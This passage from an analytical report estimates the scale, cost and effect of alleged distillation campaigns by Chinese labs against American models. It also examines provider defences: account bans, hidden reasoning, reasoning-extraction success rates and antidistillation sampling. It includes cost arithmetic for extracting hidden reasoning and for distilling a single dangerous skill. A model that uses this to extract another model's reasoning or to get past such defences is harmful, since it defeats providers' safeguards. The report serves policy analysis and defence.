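| OpenAI | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 in those two days, 15,000 by 28 July |

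The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and had not answered the state-run *Global Times* when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that similar accusations from the US government lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

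All these counts are allegations by companies that compete with the accused. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures. It also treats them as lower bounds, because Anthropic reported each as "over" some number and could count only the activity it detected.

Even a lower bound on exchanges may overstate the amount of training data, however, because some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. In a joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. Anthropic has not published how many of the exchanges went into training a model.

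The agencies accuse six Chinese firms of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since late 2024, but these figures are too vague to settle the matter. Some of the detail is also doubtful. The list of models they say DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1.

### From exchanges to tokens

None of the three companies has published token counts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. CNAS applied the same range to Google's figure and got 1 to 2.5 billion. For the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates, the same range gives 288 to 720 billion.

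The Alibaba figures average 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, or about seven a second. At 10,000 tokens each, the operators would have collected 6.4 billion tokens a day, as much as the higher estimate for R1's whole fine-tuning set. Each of the 25,000 accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have.

The assumption about length matters a great deal, and for agent tasks it may be far off. When a model works as an agent, it takes a step, such as running a command, then reads the result and takes another. Each step is usually a new request that includes the whole transcript so far. If every step adds k tokens, a task of n steps makes the teacher process

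k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2

tokens, although the finished transcript has only nk. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the teacher processes about 5 million tokens to produce a transcript of 100,000.

If ten million exchanges all came from tasks like this one, they would make up 100,000 tasks containing 10 billion tokens of distinct text, a tenth of what Lambert's lower assumption gives. But the teacher would have processed about 500 billion tokens. Anthropic said that MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, so much of that traffic may have looked like this.

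### From tokens to chips and money

Epoch AI used a round number for MiniMax, ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens, which makes 100 billion tokens. A standard rule estimates the computing power needed to train on them:

operations ≈ 6 × (active parameters) × (tokens)

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The model uses one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. Only active parameters count because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time.

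A student of R1's design would therefore need

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations

to train on the whole set once. Epoch AI estimates that R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so this is about half a percent of R1's training.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training if it runs at 40% of its rated speed. At that speed, the example run would take about 15,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3, R1's base model, at $5.6 million. At a similar price per chip-hour, the example run would cost about $31,000.

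The developer needs many chips at once because a model this large doesn't fit on a few. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 671 billion parameters needs nearly 11 terabytes, the memory of more than 130 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would finish the run in about five days. A developer who trained only a small set of added parameters could use far fewer chips.

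Companies charge the most for tokens that the model writes and much less for tokens it reads, especially if it has just read the same text in an earlier step. An assumed price for the output of a top closed model is $25 per million tokens. In contrast, a 100-million-token run of AISI's simulated network attack with Anthropic's Opus models cost $85, or $0.85 per million tokens, probably because the model was mostly rereading its own transcript.

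| Data | Tokens | Training, in H100-hours | Share of R1's training | Tokens at $0.85 to $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's fine-tuning set | 4 billion | 600 | 0.02% | $3,400 to $100,000 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | 3,100 | 0.1% | $17,000 to $500,000 |
| Ten million exchanges | 100 billion | 15,000 | 0.6% | $85,000 to $2.5 million |
| Alibaba, at 10,000 tokens per exchange | 288 billion | 44,000 | 1.6% | $245,000 to $7.2 million |
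| Alibaba, at 25,000 tokens per exchange | 720 billion | 111,000 | 4% | $612,000 to $18 million |

The table's figures are for a student with 37 billion active parameters that trains once on every token. Developers often go over a fine-tuning set two or three times, which multiplies the training hours but not the cost of the tokens. For those sets, the cost in the first two rows is what the developer would have paid a closed model's provider.

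In every row, buying the tokens costs more than training on them, even at the lower price. The actual cost may be lower, since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, which they don't estimate. Even a hundred billion tokens at the full output price would have raised that figure by less than half.

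Distillation on this scale is affordable because it only adds to a model that somebody has already pre-trained. A company that owns both models can use far more data. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, so the smaller models saw as much data as the larger one. At $25 per million tokens, an outsider would pay $250 million for, say, ten trillion tokens of pre-training text.

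### Long agent tasks

Examples of agent tasks cost more because each demonstration may take a hundred queries, while an ordinary question takes one. At AISI's rate, 10,000 runs of its simulated network attack would cost $850,000. Many of those runs would fail, and failed runs are much less useful to copy.

To collect demonstrations of tasks such as repairing a large program or moving through a network, the developer also has to give the teacher a program or network to work on and build a way to check the result. Lambert says that finding prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, especially prompts with carefully designed environments that the developer can reuse for reinforcement learning.

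A closed teacher can help with this too. Anthropic believes some of the accused labs wanted Claude to write tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. That would take far fewer queries than the millions in the table, since the model being trained can attempt each task many times.

### The teacher as a grader

Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, by having it score answers against a marking scheme. A grader generates few tokens, but it has to read every answer it scores.

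Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds of 8,000 attempts each (invented but not unusual numbers), so the teacher has to grade 8 million attempts. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long and the teacher's input price is $5 per million tokens, grading costs $400,000. If each attempt is 10 million tokens long, grading costs $400 million, and the teacher may not be able to read a whole attempt at once. A developer could show the teacher only the finished work, but the teacher might then miss a shortcut taken along the way.

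CNAS uses the same two lengths to argue that using an American model as a grader probably has very different effects on short and long problems. It adds that a weak model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether someone has correctly rewritten a whole codebase in another language. A strong grader is therefore most valuable on the tasks where it is also most expensive to use.

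Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest closed models as graders in large training runs, because it would cost too much and graders give messy results. The DeepSeek figures support this, since its 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 2% of the run above even if all of them had been used for grading. Lambert thinks the firm was more likely running a small experiment or collecting examples to start building its own grader. A developer with its own grader pays for the closed model's judgements once and can then score as many attempts as its chips allow.

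### Which input is scarce?

A developer can quickly collect answers in bulk if the provider does not block its queries. At the rate alleged for Alibaba's affiliates, it could collect a million answers in under two days and ten million in 16 days. It could also start soon after a model's release. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Collecting ten million answers and training on them could therefore take about three weeks, much less than the lags of four months or more between closed and open-weight models.

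Lambert says that a student model learns much better from a teacher's reasoning than from its conclusions. Most closed services hide that reasoning, so the most useful answers are scarce. If the campaigns that Google and OpenAI describe obtained hidden reasoning, each query was more useful than an ordinary one, which may be why the campaigns were so small.

A strong base model costs far more than the queries. Training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 180 times as many as the example run, and most of them went into pre-training. CNAS estimates that a training run large enough to measure distillation's effect would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But many developers can avoid this cost by downloading a published base model, as DeepSeek did for the models it distilled from R1. Only a lab that wants to beat every existing open-weight model is likely to need its own.

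Reinforcement learning is harder to avoid because the student has to learn from its own attempts, which a developer can't buy from another company. Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Writing a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six, but writing takes more chip-hours because a chip works much less efficiently when it generates text one token at a time.

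Longer tasks require much more computing power. A student of R1's design would need about 2.4 × 10²² operations to write and learn from eight million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, close to the total for the fine-tuning run. At a million tokens per attempt, the same number of attempts would take a hundred times as many operations, more than half the total used in R1's entire training. Developers would make fewer attempts at such long tasks, but they'd still need far more computing power than for fine-tuning.

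Experiments also need chips. Lambert points out that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse for reasons nobody predicted, so a developer has to try several mixtures of data. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

The scarcest input for a Chinese lab near the frontier is computing power for pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments, followed by well-designed tasks. CNAS thinks the shortage of tasks may be worse in China, where fewer companies sell expert-written data and training environments than in the United States.

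This helps explain why a firm would send tens of millions of queries that it could in principle replace with its own work. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. The Olmo 3 team spent millions of chip-hours generating and processing synthetic data, many times the chip-hours the table gives for training on that data. A lab that is short of chips but not money can instead use a closed model to do that work on the provider's hardware. CNAS argues more broadly that such capable firms would be making a remarkable mistake if the campaigns were not worthwhile. That is reasonable, but a campaign costing a few million dollars could be worthwhile even if the improvement were quite small.

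Someone who wants a single dangerous skill needs far fewer queries, tokens and chips. One pass of training R1 on 20,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would take about 31 chip-hours, and the base model is free to download. They would be limited by whether they could get a closed teacher to answer dangerous requests, and whether they had the expertise and equipment to tell which answers work.

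## How much of the catching up is due to distillation?

Distillation from closed models probably shortens the lag by a few months, though nobody has measured the effect directly. The fullest analysis so far suggests that training on a stronger model's outputs lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. A threefold reduction would shorten the lag by about four to seven months. But developers could get part of that reduction from open-weight models or their own synthetic data, so distillation from a rival's closed model perhaps accounts for only two to four months.

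### The experiment nobody can run

To measure distillation's effect, an analyst would have to compare the actual lag with the lag there would have been if followers could not train on closed models' outputs. According to CNAS, this would require training a Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts don't have the base model, the developer's private training data or the distilled data, which came from many companies hosting American models. The runs would also be expensive, and Epoch AI projects that their cost will pass $1 billion by 2027.

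Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much distillation contributes to the catching up. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, since coding skill may be easier to extract from a model's answers. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese labs had used their limited computing power to train the skills customers pay for.

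The history of the gap is also hard to interpret. According to approximate figures that SCSP took from an Epoch AI chart, the best Chinese model was 26 ECI points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only 3 behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to 9 points. American agencies date the Chinese distillation campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap grew during their first year. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause, but it is weak, because Chinese developers may have copied American models on a smaller scale earlier, and the gap might have grown faster without the campaigns. The gap also shrank again after the largest alleged campaigns, to 5 points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, though SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

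A longer lag would be just as hard to interpret. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind, and points to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation, which are all happening at once.

The answer also depends on what followers are assumed to lose. If closed models had never been available, followers would have needed another source for years' worth of training data. If access to closed models ended tomorrow, they would keep the data they had already collected and the models they had trained on it. A ban on training with any model's outputs would be much broader, because it would also rule out open-weight teachers and developers' own synthetic data. People who disagree about how much distillation matters are often answering different versions of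 the question.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

In April 2026 Ho asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up by using it more efficiently. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in roughly this position. For example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with less computing power can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because if both adopt an improvement, the richer lab still has ten times the computing power.

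The leading labs are probably better placed to invent new methods, although a shortage of chips does push labs to be inventive and DeepSeek has produced important methods of its own. Labs need computing power to test ideas, and some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more computing power in larger training runs. The leaders also pay better. Ho estimates that early-career salaries are around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that they are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

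Copying methods helps followers catch up, but slowly. Even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, while the leaders kept advancing. Leaders benefit from copying too, because they read their followers' papers and hire their researchers. Ho cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value isn't directly comparable with computing power, but the estimate gives little reason to think that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

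Training on rivals' outputs mainly helps developers who are behind, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Ho guesses, with little confidence, that this narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The saving can be much larger for a developer who wants only a few narrow skills.

### How good is the evidence for a several-fold saving?

The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers provide some evidence. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training computation they needed by a factor of several on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and by a factor of at least a hundred on the MATH benchmark. Because the savings differ so much between the two tests, they are weak evidence about general ability.

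R1's students also fell short of the standard of keeping about 95% of the original's performance across many subjects. The 32-billion-parameter student needs about as much computation per token as R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, but it scored only 87% as high on GPQA-Diamond. The 14-billion-parameter student kept 97% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 83% on GPQA-Diamond. Ho describes these students as learning from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on written answers, so they are better evidence of what an outsider can do with a closed model than Ho supposed.

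Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, training computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so this is a sixfold saving. Ho treats it as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, which was only one part of the training recipe. The token count also leaves out the millions of chip-hours that the Olmo 3 team used for synthetic data. When a follower queries a closed model, the provider does much of that computation, so the sixfold figure may exaggerate the follower's saving less than the Olmo 3 team's.

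The last case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But such votes are a weak test of ability, since Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers rated ChatGPT's imitators highly even when the imitators had gained no ability. Ho also notes that mini models are worse at recalling facts. Unlike outside developers, OpenAI can train on its own model's full probabilities and on as many outputs as it likes. Having fewer parameters also makes a model cheaper to run, but doesn't show how much computation went into making it.

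These cases reasonably suggest a saving of about threefold, but they don't show how much of it depends on closed models. DeepSeek and OpenAI were distilling models they owned. Lambert expects developers to keep using open-weight models as teachers now that the best of them are so strong, and suggests they may be easier to distil from because anyone can modify them. A lab that lost access to Claude could switch to one of these. Its new teacher would be several months behind the frontier, which would set the lab back, but much less than having no teacher.

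### Turning a saving into months

Suppose a model's ability depends on its effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. A follower with k times less effective compute than the frontier is therefore behind by

t = 12 × log(k) / log(g)

months. If distillation makes the follower's computing power m times as productive, k falls to k/m, and the lag shrinks by

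months gained = 12 × log(m) / log(g)

With m = 3 and g = 10, that is 12 × 0.477 / 1, or 5.7 months.

Two estimates from 2024 give a range for g. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to five-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3. Multiplying the two kinds of growth gives a central value for g of about 13 and a range from about 7 to 26. The efficiency estimate predates reasoning models, so the true figure could now be higher.

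| Saving from distillation (m) | g = 7 | g = 10 | g = 13 | g = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.5 months | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 times | 11.0 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

A threefold saving is worth four to seven months across this range. If open-weight teachers and homemade data could replace half of those months, closed models would account for about two to three and a half months. Epoch AI put the average lag for Chinese models at seven months between 2023 and 2025, so without closed models to distill from, the lag would have been nine to ten and a half months. The one-half share is a guess, and the result depends more on it than on the exact value of g.

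A given saving gains less time when the frontier moves faster. Ho expects AI to speed up research at the leading labs more than at their rivals, which would raise g. How soon that will happen is unclear. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) discussed this question and whether distillation explains the gap with Denain, who heads Epoch AI's insights team. Denain found it striking that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month, but did not see strong evidence that AI progress would soon sustain its own acceleration. Lambert's main takeaway was how uncertain both of them were about where AI is heading.

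The formula doesn't work for narrow skills. At g = 13, it would convert a hundredfold saving, such as the one on MATH, into over 21 months, far longer than the whole lag. Distillation can't put a student that far ahead of its teacher. The saving more plausibly means that the follower can match its teacher on that skill about as soon as it has collected the answers and trained on them. For someone who wants one dangerous ability, distillation could therefore remove most of the wait after the teacher's release, even if it shortens the lag in general ability by only a few months.

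The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the threefold figure. At g = 13, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power but otherwise equal would be 10.8 months behind. Chinese labs averaged seven months behind, so other factors made up nearly four months, equivalent to needing about 2.2 times less computing power. That figure is the net effect of all these factors, including copied methods, China's own inventions and any advantage the leaders have in talent.

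But the computing shortage may be much smaller than tenfold. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. That alone would produce a lag of about six months, slightly less than the seven that Epoch AI measured. If this estimate is right, Chinese labs have no net efficiency advantage to explain, and any gain from distillation must have offset disadvantages elsewhere. The two estimates of the computing gap cover different companies and years, and computing budgets are only a proxy for the computation that goes into a model. Working out how much distillation contributes therefore requires a better estimate of the computing gap as well as of m.

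### The case that followers depend on it

A US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer, takes a similar view. It argues that Chinese labs have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models.

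The best argument for heavy dependence is that the stages of training build on each other. As CNAS explains, a model that has learned from good worked solutions can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning. It then learns from harder examples and develops better strategies, which its developer can feed into the pre-training of the next model. A modest amount of distilled data early on could therefore have much larger effects than its share of the training would suggest. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the result, the others can also learn from it without querying the American model, so the known distillation campaigns may understate how far the whole Chinese industry depends on American models.

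Remarks by people in China support this. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that "Chinese AI companies must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers short of chips because they can save the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

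Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents shows how common distillation is, but it is much less informative about the leading models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They built 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material for smaller models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to help a small model plan the work of several AI agents.

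By then GPT-4o was nearly two years old, so that team was hardly trying to match the frontier. According to Reuters, the Chinese government encourages distillation mainly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. That goal differs from closing the gap with the best American models, and a company can pursue it just as well with an older teacher model.

### The case for engineering and reinforcement learning

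Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they can follow so quickly. Toner considers several other factors at least as important, including legitimate ones, such as the inventiveness of Chinese scientists, and illegitimate ones, such as intrusions and insiders. Toner acknowledged that public information doesn't show how large the boost is. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work similarly disputed the US official's claim, telling Reuters that distillation is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

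The main technical argument against crediting distillation with most of the catching up is that a follower still has to do reinforcement learning on its own chips. Ho reports Lambert's point that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own before it can reason in many different settings. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly calls synthetic data from frontier models a "fantastic" and fairly efficient starting point for reasoning, but denies that it is the primary driver of Chinese progress or that Chinese labs would suffer massively without it.

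This argument and the one from CNAS involve the same mechanism but differ on what would happen without it. If a lab could reach the same starting point with a few more weeks of its own work, losing the closed teacher would delay it by those weeks, but if a weaker starting point leaves reinforcement learning stuck on easy problems, the loss would grow with each stage. R1 suggests that strong developers can manage on their own. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning accounted for much of the model's progress, though the base model may have learned from other models' outputs on web pages in its training data.

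*Interconnected's Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would only temporarily set back the labs that rely on it. Independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies could fall back on their own data, such as ByteDance's videos or records of how people use Xiaomi's devices. China's data suppliers would also grow to meet the new demand. If that is right, blocking access would lengthen the lag at first but the effect would fade, so a forecaster should not add the same number of months to every later model.

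The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. If distillation narrowed the gap by only three or four months, it could still be the biggest single reason the gap narrowed, or it could fall well short of that if copied methods, talent and better engineering each contributed more.

### A company that says it doesn't distil

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, comes closest to a control case. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to train on competitors' outputs in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic has not accused of distillation. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's models.

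This seems to support the view that catching up depends heavily on distillation, particularly as ByteDance has plenty of data and has had nearly three years to find substitutes. But it is one company, and others may have overtaken it because of management, priorities or talent. Its ban is also stricter than losing access to American models would be, because itcovers open-weight models too, including Chinese ones that carry no political risk, as Hu Zhe (2026) explains in *反蒸馏* ("Against distillation"). The comparison therefore shows at most what a lab gives up by refusing to distill from any outside model.

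Even ByteDance can't fully avoid training on other models' outputs, since, as Hu notes, AI-written text has already spread through the world's training data. In August 2025 the company published two versions of a 36-billion-parameter base model, one with synthetic instruction data in its pre-training and one without, because such data might affect later research. Anyone can fine-tune both in the same way and compare the results. This is a small version of the paired experiment that CNAS describes, but it tests the effect of synthetic data in general and doesn't directly measure the effect of access to a rival's best model.

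### What if the frontier slows down?

How much followers depend on closed models matters most if the leaders change pace. In 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slowing, or "pacing", frontier development. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should instead ask what the gap would look like if American labs slowed down. To answer this, they divide Chinese models' abilities into a homegrown part and a US-derived part. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in Chinese labs' own work.

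A simple model shows why today's lag can't answer the question. Suppose that each year a follower gains h points on the ECI from its own work, plus a fraction k of whatever gap remains. The second part grows with the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy:

yearly gain = h + k × gap

Now take two followers with invented values of h and k, both 8 points behind a frontier that advances 14 points a year. The first makes most of its progress through its own work, with h = 10 and k = 0.5, and gains 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 points a year. The second mostly copies, with h = 2 and k = 1.5, and gains 2 + 1.5 × 8 = 14 points a year. Both stay nearly seven months behind the frontier, so measuring their current lag can't show which one mostly copies.

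They react very differently if the frontier drops to half speed. The table gives the time each needs to reach a capability 14 points above today's frontier:

| | Frontier developers | Mostly homegrown follower | Mostly copying follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier at full speed | 12 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| Frontier at half speed | 24 months | 23 months | 30 months |

The slowdown delays the homegrown follower by four months and the copying follower by 11. The homegrown follower now reaches the capability a month before the frontier developers. If it publishes its weights, there is no period in which only a closed model has the capability, and defenders lose the head start that a closed release would have given them. The frontier developers still lead the copying follower by six months, almost as much as before.

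*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. That holds for distillation and espionage, but smuggled chips would work just as well during a slowdown, and so would training environments that a Chinese lab has already bought. So a slowdown would affect part of what tilmanr and Schaeffer count as US-derived no more than it would affect homegrown ability, at least for a while.

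Parrack is fairly optimistic about a slowdown because American labs have more computing power than their rivals. A lab with 3.5 times the computing power might do research only about 1.9 times as fast as a rival of equal ability, since more experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns. If an American lab advances 14 points a year, a rival relying wholly on its own work would gain about 7.4, so the American lab could slow to nearly half speed before that rival began to catch up. But Parrack warns that the lead matters little if other countries can take most of it overnight by distilling or stealing models.

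This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation. They think it plausibly has a large influence on Chinese models and is easier to fix than most of the other American contributions. In the example, if all copying stopped while the frontier ran at half speed, the frontier would gain 7 points a year, the first follower 10, and the second 2. The first follower would still catch up, but in a little under three years instead of about 20 months. The second would fall further behind every year.

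## How far do account checks, hidden reasoning and altered outputs slow distillation?

A company that sells access to a model can make the model harder to distil by checking who its customers are, limiting their use, hiding the model's reasoning, or altering its answers so that they are less useful for training other models. These controls make distillation more expensive, and since autumn 2026 they may have greatly reduced how much reasoning outsiders extract. But no public evidence shows that any of them has lengthened the lag.

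### What each control changes

Two formulas show where a control can act on a distillation campaign:

days to collect = answers needed / (accounts × answers per account per day)

cost per answer = price of a query + price of an account / answers it yields before a ban

| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Identity and regional checks | The price of an account |
| Usage limits | Answers per account per day |
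| Banning coordinated accounts | The number of accounts, and what each yields before a ban |
| Summaries instead of full reasoning, no output probabilities | The value of each answer, and so the number needed |
| Altered outputs | The value of each answer, sometimes for honest customers too |
| Watermarks | None of these directly, but they help prove copying afterwards |

None of these controls does much to delay the start of distillation. An account that has already passed the checks can usually query a new model on the day it goes on sale, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed. Only withholding the model from some customers would reliably delay the start.

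### Account checks, limits and bans

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it says three Chinese firms got around this with fraudulent accounts. Others can buy access through what CNAS describes as a mature market in "transfer stations", services that resell access to American models. The top reseller of Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. A relay service called CloseAI lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses, so for these buyers regional checks raise the price of access but don't prevent it.

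The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day, so a usage limit low enough to stop them would also stop many programmers. The NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend looking for unusual patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions with far more usage than expected for their price.

OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's defences. OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less data, higher costs and slower progress.

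The cost formula can roughly estimate the effect of faster bans. Suppose an account costs $20 and a query costs 25 cents (both invented). The alleged Alibaba accounts yielded about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, so the account added less than two cents to the cost of each answer. If the provider had banned every account after one day, each would have yielded about 26 exchanges at the same rate, and the account would have added 77 cents per answer. A million answers would then cost about $1 million instead of $270,000, which a company that trains large models could still afford.

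Providers also have to distinguish distillers from customers who behave much like them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation method has benign uses. A company testing its own chatbot, for example, may ask a stronger model to grade thousands of answers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Early services often returned the probabilities of likely next tokens. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have since restricted access to these probabilities because of the risk of extraction. OpenAI shows only summaries of its reasoning models' working, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. Recent measurements of the lag therefore already include whatever delay these restrictions cause, and a forecaster shouldn't add it again. Only new or stronger controls could lengthen the lag further.

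OpenAI tested how much full reasoning helps a student model by training copies of one model on either exact reasoning or summaries with final answers. After fine-tuning and some light reinforcement learning, the copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) and 凤凰网. Summaries therefore make each answer less useful for distilling at least one dangerous skill.

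Hidden reasoning can sometimes be extracted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the July 2026 campaign, which OpenAI partly attributed to Moonshot, was designed to do this. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures are averages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

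If real campaigns had the same success rates, a distiller would need 500 attempts for each piece of reasoning instead of about two. At 25 cents an attempt, the cost of a million pieces would rise from about $460,000 to $125 million, which would make large-scale extraction uneconomic. But one type of attempt may still work fairly often even when the average success rate is low, and a distiller would concentrate on that type.

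Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" from actual use that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The company was counting extracted reasoning tokens, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers, and Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

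### Answers that teach less

A provider can also return full reasoning but alter it so that a student learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. Before the teacher chooses each token, the provider uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much every possible token would harm a model trained on it. It then changes the teacher's scores:

adjusted score = original score + λ × estimated harm

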